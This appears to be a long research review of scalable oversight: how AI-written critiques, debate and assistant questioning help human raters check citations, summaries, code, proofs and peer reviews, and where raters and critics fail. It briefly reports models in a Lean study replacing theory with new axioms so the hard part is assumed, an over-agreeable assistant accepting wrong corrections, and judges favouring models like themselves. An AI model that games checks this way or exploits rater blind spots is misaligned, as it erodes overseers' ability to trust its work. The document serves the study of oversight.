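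*OmniScientist* (2025) reports a similar pattern for answers to scientific questions. Answers with more references scored higher even when they discussed individual works only briefly, while answers that interpreted a few important works more carefully often scored lower.

The quality of a source may not matter much to users either. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant preference for news sources based on their quality rating or political leaning. When both answers cited at least one news source, the number of citations no longer had a significant effect, so a preference for more references may depend on the subject or on what the other answer offers.

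#### Researchers were more selective

People who know a field seem to judge references more carefully. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' preferences between answers based on scientific papers. These researchers favoured extra citations much less strongly than the public site's users did, and clearly preferred citations that supported the text.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 of these comparisons from 102 researchers. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with the formula

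diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to the same paper give a diversity of 0, while one citation to each of four papers gives 2. A simple count would treat the two answers alike.

The researchers preferred a wider range of sources but not repeated references to them. A one-standard-deviation advantage in source diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same advantage in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance.

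Hou and colleagues found effects in the same directions in a smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level expertise. These judges also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of winning. A missing reference is easy to see, so this doesn't show that the judges would also notice when a real paper didn't support a claim.

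Both groups had access to the cited sources, but we don't know how often they read them. Although the results are again correlations, they suggest that the habit of counting references is avoidable, and that developers should be careful about applying findings from ordinary users to specialist raters.

Even careful evaluators may rely more on appearance when the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and fluent writing and plausible citations could then hide errors in what the answers meant.

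Using an AI judge wouldn't remove the problem. Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists in answers and had four language models compare the answers without access to the sources. The models reacted much more to references that looked wrong than to links that led to the wrong place. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the models' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points, while swapping the web addresses so they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points.

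#### Making citations easier to check

Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters clear rules for judging citations and tools that find the key passages. A useful tool would show each passage beside the claim it is meant to support, with enough surrounding text to reveal a missing qualification. The rater could then mark whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. An extra reference that failed this check would not raise the answer's rating.

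If raters see only passages that the policy cites, the policy still controls the evidence. A separate program or another person could also search for evidence against the answer. Raters would need to see when the results of that search conflict with the policy's citations. For the strawberry sentence, they would see both the 58.8 mg figure and the range of 5 to 50 mg before deciding whether "significant" was fair.

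A developer could test the procedure by replacing some of the references in sound answers with real but irrelevant ones. If raters gave the altered answers the same scores, they would be rewarding answers for having references, whether or not those references support the claims.

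## Critiques of prose, mathematics and other open-ended answers

Code is unusually well suited to critiques. A critic can often quote the one or two lines that contain a bug and briefly explain what goes wrong, and the rater can often run the program to check. All three are true of the prefix check in the "/safedir" function.

Most open-ended answers can have flaws that are hard to quote, agree on or verify. If a summary leaves out the most important event, a critique has no faulty sentence to quote. Sensible people can disagree about whether a paragraph is too vague. A mathematical proof may go wrong in a single line, but a rater may need to know a lot of mathematics to see why. Raters can check many factual claims by searching, but not whether an answer covers enough.

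### Summaries and what they leave out

Saunders and colleagues ran the main experiment on prose in 2022, with models from before ChatGPT. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom. According to a critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater can confirm this from the story's last words.

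In the experiment, contractors looked for flaws in summaries of texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people trying to mislead. For each kind, one contractor worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques, which the model had written at different levels of randomness so that they would vary. A program removed duplicates and put those the model rated most helpful at the top. The contractor could adopt a critique with one click, edit it, or write a new one.

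Contractors with critiques reported about 50% more flaws than those without and took only slightly longer. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as unassisted contractors wrote in total, and edited 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They wrote up about half as many flaws themselves as unassisted contractors did, perhaps because the model had already listed what they would have found, or because they searched less. They mostly picked from the model's list, much as CriticGPT's reviewers did two years later.

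Most of the extra flaws were minor, but contractors also found more major and critical ones. Complaints about missing material increased the most, and most of the model's critiques were also of this kind. These complaints are easy to make because every summary leaves something out. After confirming that a detail is missing, a rater still has to decide whether the summary should have included it.

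The critiques also lowered the ratings. Contractors working alone found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. There were no correct ratings to compare these with, so the assisted contractors may have been more accurate or just harsher.

The misleading summaries allow a better check on the complaints. Their writers recorded the flaw they had planted, which assisted contractors found much more often, and judged whether every other complaint about their summary was valid. They accepted 71% of complaints from assisted contractors and 73% from unassisted ones, so precision hardly changed. The number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. These figures imply that invalid complaints also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The writers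 may have been reluctant to admit flaws they hadn't intended, so some of the complaints they rejected may have been valid.

This is good evidence that critiques helped people find flaws in short summaries. It is weaker evidence about difficult prose, because contractors needed at most about ten minutes per task and could do it fairly well alone. The critic was also trained on critiques written by the same group of contractors, so its critiques probably resembled theirs. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving people critiques while they compared answers, which is closer to how data for reward models is collected, but found that task harder to work with.

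### Questioning an unreliable assistant

A rater who doubts a written critique can't ask the critic to explain it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question an assistant as much as they liked. The researchers called the design sandwiching, a term from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model has knowledge that the participants lack but performs worse than experts, so experts can check afterwards whether the participants got reliable answers out of it. This experiment used answer keys instead of experts.

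One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used questions about 5,000-word stories, taken from the collection used in the debate studies, with a limit of five minutes per question. The assistant was a chatbot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. On the second task it was given the story, which the participants did not have time to read in full.

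| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined verdict of four people questioning it | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or careful readers, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. This is unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in their reviews that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

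The participants' notes suggest why. On the stories, they asked the assistant to quote the passage with the answer, then looked for the quotation in the text. On the exams, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long arguments. Some asked about each option as a true-or-false question in a new conversation, so that the assistant would not just defend its earlier answer. Others asked for definitions and individual facts before mentioning the full question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". A rater could use the same methods on a critic, for example by asking it to quote the lines that support its complaint.

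The assistant could also be too agreeable. It usually accepted a participant's correction, which helped when the participant was right but did harm when the participant had misunderstood.

The results for each task come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best performer from each group of five because they wanted participants who knew less than the model, and those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help. Including them would raise the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, so the gains from using the assistant would probably be smaller. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which ordinary raters don't. This may have taught them when to trust the assistant, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

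They also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant. The combined verdict reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but was right on only 81% of those. In some transcripts, people accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know the subject and had little means of checking.

### Climate answers with known flaws

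In late 2023, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues tested critiques on answers closer to those in ordinary chatbot use (*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, 2024). They asked several models to answer questions about climate change in three or four sentences. The 32 raters, who all had at least a bachelor's degree in a climate-related field, scored each answer on eight qualities: style, clarity, correct language, tone, accuracy, specificity, completeness and how well it conveyed uncertainty.

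GPT-4 wrote a separate critique for each quality. For the last four qualities, the researchers also gave it Wikipedia paragraphs, where available, and told it to quote them. Raters who saw the critiques marked more issues in GPT-4's answers than raters who didn't, but the researchers had no verified list of issues for those answers.

They therefore wrote 30 more answers, each with one particular issue, and gave them to three raters with critiques and three without:

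| Who found the issue | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three raters | 83% | 93% |
| At least two of three | 60% | 77% |
| All three | 33% | 43% |

The majority result is the most relevant to a developer who takes a vote among raters. A majority of the assisted raters found 23 issues, compared with 18 for the unassisted raters. Even if the 23 included all 18, a difference of five would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The direction agrees with the result on misleading summaries, but the test is too small to estimate the gain reliably.

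Like CriticGPT's trial, this test used only flawed answers, so it can't show how often a critique would lead raters to mark down a sound one. The percentages also depend partly on how raters labelled the problems they noticed. No rater found the issue called "anecdotal evidence", but all of them gave that answer a low score for accuracy and marked it as incorrect, having noticed a problem and given it a different name.

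#### When is an answer incomplete?

False alarms are a particular worry here because of the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-4 a statement such as "the answer addresses everything the question asks for" and told it to express its disagreement, or to reply "No Critique" if it fully agreed. An answer limited to four sentences nearly always leaves out something that GPT-4 could cite as a reason to disagree.

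One question was how much cows contribute to climate change. The answer said that cattle and other livestock cause about 5.5% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. GPT-4 criticized the answer for not mentioning ways to reduce emissions, such as eating less meat, and supported this with a real quotation from Wikipedia, although the question wasn't about reducing emissions.

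Another question was when the public became aware of carbon dioxide's effects on the climate. The answer gave the late 20th century and mentioned the founding of the UN's climate panel in 1988. GPT-4 criticized it for omitting a warning by Glenn Seaborg in 1966 and a study by John Sawyer in 1972. This critique is more relevant, although a scientist's study isn't evidence that the public knew. Raters gave the answer an average of 1.6 out of 5 for completeness, but we don't know what they would have given it without the critique.

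Raters often disagreed about such issues even when they had critiques. Two raters judging the same GPT-4 answer agreed on whether it lacked detail only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

Raters who found a critique unhelpful tended to give the answer a higher score. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters didn't follow the critiques blindly. It does suggest that raters rejected some critiques, but people may also call a critique helpful simply because they agree with it. Raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies found more issues than raters who had never seen any, even when they worked without critiques. They may have learned what to look for or become stricter.

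### Answers that a rater had called flawless

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues looked for mistakes in a much broader set of answers. They took ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as "flawless", most of it unrelated to code, and had CriticGPT critique each answer. This version of CriticGPT was trained only on criticising code and did not use the search procedure. When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique.

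In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. For comparison, second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

The 24% and 6% figures come from different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding problems. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate rating of "flawless" answers without that filter. The answers CriticGPT flagged were probably worse on average, so even an unassisted rater would have marked down more than 6% of them.

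Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and CriticGPT claims a problem in 300. Contractors with critiques mark down 24% of those, or 72. Unassisted raters check all 1,000 and mark down 60, including 45 of the 300. On those 300 answers, then, contractors with critiques mark down 24% and unassisted raters mark down 15%. If CriticGPT had claimed problems in only 200 answers, contractors marking down the same 24% would have marked down 48, fewer than the 60 that unassisted raters marked down across the whole set.

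The figures make more sense as a measure of how best to use contractors' time. Reviewing 100 answers picked by CriticGPT leads to 24 substantial downgrades, compared with 6 from 100 ordinary second ratings. This is useful for a company that can't check every answer twice, but it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing which answers to review from the benefit of reading a critique. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same chosen answers to two groups of raters and showing the critique to only one group.

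Nobody checked the downgrades against a correct verdict, so some may also have been wrong. A contractor who reads a specific complaint and has to say whether it matters may be more likely to find fault than one who rates the answer without seeing a complaint.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is closer to code than prose is, because a mistake is often in one line and mathematicians can usually agree about it once someone points it out. But a rater can't run a written proof, and has to decide how much reasoning the proof may leave out.

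#### Errors, gaps and matters of style

Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Here are three proofs, made up for illustration:

1. "Both n² and n are even, so their sum is even."
2. "n² + n equals n(n + 1), so it is even."
3. "If n is even, then n² is even, and the sum of two even numbers is even. If n is odd, then n² is odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even."

The first proof contains an error. If n is 3, then n² is 9, and both numbers are odd. Their sum is 12, so the claim is still true, and a rater who tests it on a few numbers won't discover that the proof is wrong.

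The second proof doesn't explain why n(n + 1) is even. It needs one more sentence, saying that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The third proof is correct and complete enough for most readers. A critic might prefer the shorter factorisation, but that is a matter of style and shouldn't affect the verdict.

Gaps are harder to judge in a long proof. The word "clearly" may replace a step that any reader could fill in, one that takes three pages, or one that is false. How serious a gap is also depends on how strictly the proof is graded. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares several grading instructions for AI models. Under the standard instruction, the model checks whether a solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer. Under a stricter one, it must pretend not to know much mathematics, require a justification for every non-trivial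 claim and not fill in any gaps itself. The second proof above could pass under the standard instruction and fail under the stricter one. A rater who reads a critique of a proof therefore needs to know how strictly the critic graded it.

It may be more useful to ask how much work a proof needs than whether it has a defect. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a prompt that tells GPT-5.6 Sol that every published proof has compressed steps, so asking whether a defect exists is uninformative. The model instead scores how much work it would take to make the proof correct, from 0 to 10. In a test on 30 proofs, 12 of the 17 that conference reviewers had criticised as flawed scored 5 or higher, as did 2 of the 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The scores separated the two groups fairly well for such a small test, though reviewers can also be wrong about proofs.

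Comparing a proof with a standard solution creates another kind of false alarm. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge sorted differences between AI and human proofs into errors, differences in level of detail, and different routes to the same result. Two of the paper's authors, both experts, then checked 29 errors the judge had reported and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the human proof also covered cubes, which the statement did not require, and the judge had treated their absence from the AI proofs as a missing case.

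A precision of 26 out of 29, or 90%, shows that the judge's complaints were mostly right, which is encouraging for a rater who has to rely on such a judge. But it doesn't show whether the complaints helped anyone check a proof, because the experts always saw the judge's analysis and no other experts checked the same proofs without it.

#### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid much of this by writing a formal proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the reasoning from those assumptions to the formal statement has no errors or gaps, so the rater doesn't have to follow the argument.

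The rater still has to read the statement. Someone who meant to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number might by mistake restrict n to numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. The kernel would accept a proof, because no such numbers exist and so nothing can contradict the claim. Most mismatches between the formal statement and the intended one are much harder to spot. A critique that explains in ordinary language what the formal statement covers could be more useful to a rater than one that goes through the proof.

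A formal proof's assumptions also need checking. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes Lean proofs about differential equations in which models had replaced parts of the theory with new axioms or with definitions that hid their contents. Lean's kernel checks only what follows from those assumptions, so the difficult part of the problem may have been assumed rather than proved.

A formal proof also doesn't show that a written version of the argument is sound. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten results that OpenAI had published. It found no confirmed, substantial error remaining in the main results. But it warns that the formal versions prove only the statements encoded in them, and that human reviewers have not independently worked through every written proof, so some gaps in the written arguments may remain.

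#### The missing experiment

Controlled studies of people checking proofs with AI critiques are hard to find and may not exist yet, but two recent papers are related. For *LeanTutor* (2026), two graduate students scored AI feedback on 21 incorrect proofs without knowing which system had written it. They rated the feedback itself, so the study doesn't show whether it would help someone judge a proof. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes a controlled study in which people formalized proofs instead of checking them. AI help had no significant effect on how long they took.

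Other researchers tested models as checkers. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a step-by-step grading procedure cut an AI grader's false positives on written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. The grader's agreement with human evaluations of code used in proofs rose from 54.2% to only 63.3%. In *MathCoPilot*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both rejected two polished but deliberately flawed proofs. The test included no correct proofs, so we can't tell whether the models would have rejected those too.

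A good experiment would need both proofs with errors and sound proofs with harmless gaps. Researchers could start with formally checked proofs, write them out in ordinary language and have mathematicians confirm that the written versions are sound. They could then put an error into half of them and leave out an easy step in some of the others. Comparing raters' judgments with and without critiques would show whether critiques helped raters find errors and whether critiques also led them to reject sound proofs over the gaps.

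### Feedback for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers of scientific papers face an even more open-ended task, since they have to judge whether the work is original and important as well as correct. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The AI system criticised the reviews, not the papers. After a reviewer submitted a review, the system could privately suggest improvements, which the reviewer was free to ignore.

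The system looked for three problems in each review: vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and petty complaints, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic checks then tested, for example, whether the feedback was constructive and didn't just repeat the review. The whole process took about a minute and cost 50 cents per review.

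In one case, a reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2 and asked whether these answered the question. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset, which was more specific but also asked the paper's authors for something new.

The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings like this because it had to be certain and quote the paper to do so. The researchers accepted that it would miss more of them in order to avoid false claims. Nearly half of its suggestions asked reviewers to clarify concerns about methods.

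#### What the trial measured

The conference received 44,831 reviews, and the researchers chose about half at random for feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that the system judged good enough already and those whose feedback failed the checks. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all the reviews chosen for feedback, which is still a large effect.

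Being chosen for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Paper authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which it may be, but longer reviews and replies, like longer critiques, aren't necessarily more accurate.

The best evidence of quality comes from two AI researchers who compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result applies only to those who took most of the advice. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted 17.7% of suggestions, according to a count by Claude.

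None of this shows whether reviewers judged the papers more correctly. The feedback didn't significantly change reviewers' average scores before the authors replied. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown whether reviewers' judgments had improved, because nobody knew which papers deserved to be accepted. In a 2014 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions.

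*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a later trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference, that compared reviewers more directly. Organisers randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models, and the researchers compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. This prevents differences between papers from distorting the result, but when two reviewers disagree about a paper, the comparison alone can't show which is right.

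### The gains and how far they can be checked

The percentages below measure different things, so a larger gain in one row doesn't mean that help worked better there.

| Domain | Measure | Without help | With help | Ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Flaws reported | – | About 50% more | No |
| Misleading summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% | Yes, for the planted flaw |
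| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | Correct answers | 57% | 75% | Yes, an answer key |
| Timed story questions (Bowman and colleagues) | Correct answers | 49% | 77% | Yes, an answer key |
| Climate answers (Bulian and colleagues) | Planted issue found by most of three raters | 60% | 77% | Yes, for the planted issue |
| "Flawless" ChatGPT answers (McAleese and colleagues) | Answer substantially downgraded | 6% of a separate re-rating | 24% of those the critic faulted | No |
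| Mathematical proofs | Correct verdict on a proof | No controlled comparison found | No controlled comparison found | Possible, with known errors |
| Peer reviews (Thakkar and colleagues) | Review revised | 9.4% | 26.6% | No |

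## How strong the critic must be compared with the model it checks

Most of the critics described so far checked answers from models about as capable as themselves. Developers keep improving the models being checked, and better models make fewer obvious mistakes. Critiques will continue to help raters only if critics improve about as fast, or if criticising an answer takes much less ability than writing one.

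### Answering, detecting and explaining

Saunders and colleagues (2022) separated three abilities that a model can have to different degrees. In the "/safedir" case, the three would be writing a function that checks directories properly, recognizing that a given function is flawed, and stating that its prefix check lets "/safedir_old" through. The researchers compare this to someone who may know how to smile for a camera but struggle to explain why another person's smile looks fake. They call the differences between these abilities generator–discriminator–critique gaps.

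To put the three abilities on one scale, they measured how much each one improved the model's answers:

- **Answering:** the model writes one answer.
- **Detecting:** the model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The answer with the lower estimate wins.
- **Explaining:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

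The researchers then compared the chosen answer with an unselected one. A method that chooses at random wins 50% of the time, counting ties as half. A perfect method wins 75%, because half the time the better answer is the one the model would have given anyway:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%

If detecting flaws won 60% of comparisons and explaining them won 55%, the model's gap between detecting and explaining flaws would be five percentage points.

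Explaining has an advantage in this test because someone checks the critiques. On the artificial tasks, a program did the checking. When the task is to add 505,579 and 900,050, for example, a critic unsure of the answer can guess that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and the checker confirms it by adding 5 and 9. When detecting, the model has to rely on its own estimate. The researchers suspect this is why explaining did better than detecting on addition and reading comprehension. Detecting did better on summaries, so the models seem to have had information about flaws in the summaries that their critiques didn't convey.

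Some of that information may be impossible to turn into a useful critique. The researchers suggest that a model might associate a writer's style with flawed summaries without having found a flaw in the one it is checking.

#### What changed with scale

The study used five models of increasing capability. The larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, and the share in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. But the larger models also wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often, so their ability to criticise grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries.

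This is encouraging, but the gap between detecting and explaining did not close. On summaries it stayed about the same at every size. It may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, but it widened on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that the improvement in critiques would hold generally. Their training data contained more critiques of answers from larger models, which may have helped those models a little. They also trained the models only to imitate people, and didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

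#### Why raters need the flaw in words

Suppose a model reports an 80% chance that the "/safedir" function is flawed but doesn't say where. The rater may look harder, and a developer can use such scores to decide which answers to check. But a rater who still can't find the flaw has to either trust the score and pass on the model's verdict unchecked, or ignore it and give the policy credit for the flawed function.

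Training can then steer a model away from good answers it can write. If the model can write a proper directory check but can't explain why a tidy prefix check is worse, raters will keep preferring the prefix check.

A critic's explanations can also reveal flaws that a detector would never learn to find. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security weakness that nobody has discovered. A detector trained on human labels would learn to classify code with this weakness as safe, because the labellers thought it was safe. But a critic might describe the weakness well enough for a person to confirm it.

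### What training and size did for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes, all related to GPT-4, and compared them with ChatGPT models of the same sizes. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and critic training helped at each size. The researchers extended the trend to estimate that ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT running without its search procedure. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before anyone trains it on ratings.

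The comparison suggests that a critic's size is a poor guide to its strength, since special training can improve a critic as much as a large increase in size. The figure of 30 is very uncertain. The researchers call the extrapolation naive, and it goes beyond the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs. On bugs that people had found, CriticGPT was more comprehensive than ChatGPT only when it used its search procedure. A developer therefore can't assume that critic training will help as much as a 30-fold increase in size at catching the mistakes its own policy makes.

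The researchers also looked for flaws that a model could detect but not explain. They added a lot of code from other sources to make their classifiers as accurate as possible. Critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

If the classifier had detected everything the model could, the critics should have done badly on these cases. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier doesn't bring out all of a model's knowledge, and they left the gap to later work. The critics' task was also easier in one respect, because a critic could list several suspicions and succeed if one of them was the bug, while the classifier had to give one verdict. The 54% therefore shows that critics can find bugs a classifier misses, but not that they can identify which of their comments are correct.

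### The competition programs

As described earlier, the same researchers found that critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program from a pair. The contractors had twenty minutes and could not run the code, and the problems were like those in programming competitions.

ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the researchers sampled many programs for each problem and ran tests to find one that passed and one that failed. The critic wrote one critique of each of these two programs.

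Contractors were much less accurate on harder problems, which left plenty of room for improvement, but their accuracy was only slightly higher with critiques than without.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. The chance of getting at least one correct program from 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

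The tests then identify the correct program. The critic gets one attempt at each program and sees no test results, so it faces a problem that its underlying model would nearly always get wrong. Although the critic is about the size of GPT-4, it is in effect much weaker than the combination of many attempts and a test suite that produced the pair.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by giving the critic much more computation. They used an early critic without the search procedure, and a better one might have helped. False alarms also do a lot of harm when the contractor has to choose between two programs. If the critic reports a convincing fault in both, the contractor is no better able to choose, even if the fault in the failing program is real.

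The result matters because critics are meant for similar cases, where a policy produces work that neither the rater nor an ordinary critic can easily judge. It also shows that a critic that catches inserted bugs may not help with flaws in the hardest answers.

### A critic stronger than the policy

A critic stronger than the policy may be able to solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the policy's. This is practical when a developer is training a small model and already has a larger one. But the developer has no stronger critic for its best model, whose answers raters need the most help checking.

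It also widens the gap in ability between the critic and the rater. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied that gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI models in place of people. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, argued for answers, and four models of equal or lower ability judged them. The experiment used nine sets of 128 questions and about five million model calls.

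On three sets, the advocates could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate then helped all but the weakest judge, much as it did in the human studies with hidden stories. But every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. On five other sets, including mathematics, logic and science, advocates and judges had the same information. The question there was whether a judge would do better after a debate than by answering alone:

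| Judge | Effect of debate when nothing was hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

The two middle judges are the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. The benefit was small or absent for these judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weakest judge may have been unable to use the arguments.

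The researchers also let a single adviser argue for the answer it thought was right. This resembles ordinary use, where a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. On the questions with nothing hidden, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so their ratings would have rewarded most of its mistakes. With an opponent present, judges noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected slightly more of the right ones.

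A weak judge may choose the wrong answer even when given a correct explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, so a better critic would not have fixed those verdicts.

People may be better or worse than these models at judging arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models had much more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates, which would make debate look less useful than it is. They also didn't train the advocates to win. A developer can most safely conclude that a stronger critic helps most when it gives raters evidence they lack, and less when they lack the skill to check its reasoning.

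### The same model as policy and critic

Using one model to answer and criticise is convenient, and it ensures that the critic has the answering model's knowledge. Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models to do both, so that the critic could recognise any mistake the answering model could.

A policy that also serves as the critic may miss its own mistakes. For example, a policy that treats the money in the cinema till as a single sum writes the faulty ticket function from earlier. When it critiques that function, it may confirm that the sum is added up correctly and report no problem. The rater could then take the lack of a complaint as independent support for the answer.

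#### Measuring shared mistakes

A standard measure of whether two models fail on the same questions compares how often they are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a policy and a critic each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. A k of 0 means their actual agreement is also 68%, and a k of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

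The policy gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the critic would also get 4 of those 20 wrong and would answer the other 16 correctly. With a k of 0.5, observed agreement is 84%, which means that both are wrong on 12. The critic now answers only 8 of the 20 correctly, although its overall accuracy is the same as before. It might still detect errors in the policy's other 12 answers, but it has no correct answer of its own to compare them with.

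Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for each model's confidence and for whether two models that were both wrong chose the same answer. They then had nine AI models judge answers from 39 models to thousands of difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but were still significant.

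One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

#### Would another company's model help?

A critic from another developer should have different blind spots from the model it checks, but this advantage may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as chatbots and critics.

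These correlations come from multiple-choice tests, and the judges gave verdicts without writing critiques for people. The results don't show how many flaws a rater would miss because a critic came from the same family as the policy. The Codex reviewer's lower recall on code from its own underlying model is only weak evidence of such an effect in real work.

When two critics are equally accurate, the evidence is still good enough to favor the one that is a different model from the policy. A critic from another company may still make the same mistakes as the policy, so a developer could check by measuring how often each critic misses bugs in the policy's own answers.

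### A critic weaker than the policy

A weaker critic costs less to run, and a developer may have had longer to learn where it fails. It can also contribute something that the model it checks lacks. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, the researchers trained small models on particular tasks, then had them label examples for larger models. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%, and they gained more where the two models' mistakes differed. However, the small models supplied labels instead of critiques, and although they were weaker in general, their special training had made them more accurate at these tasks than the larger models were at the start.

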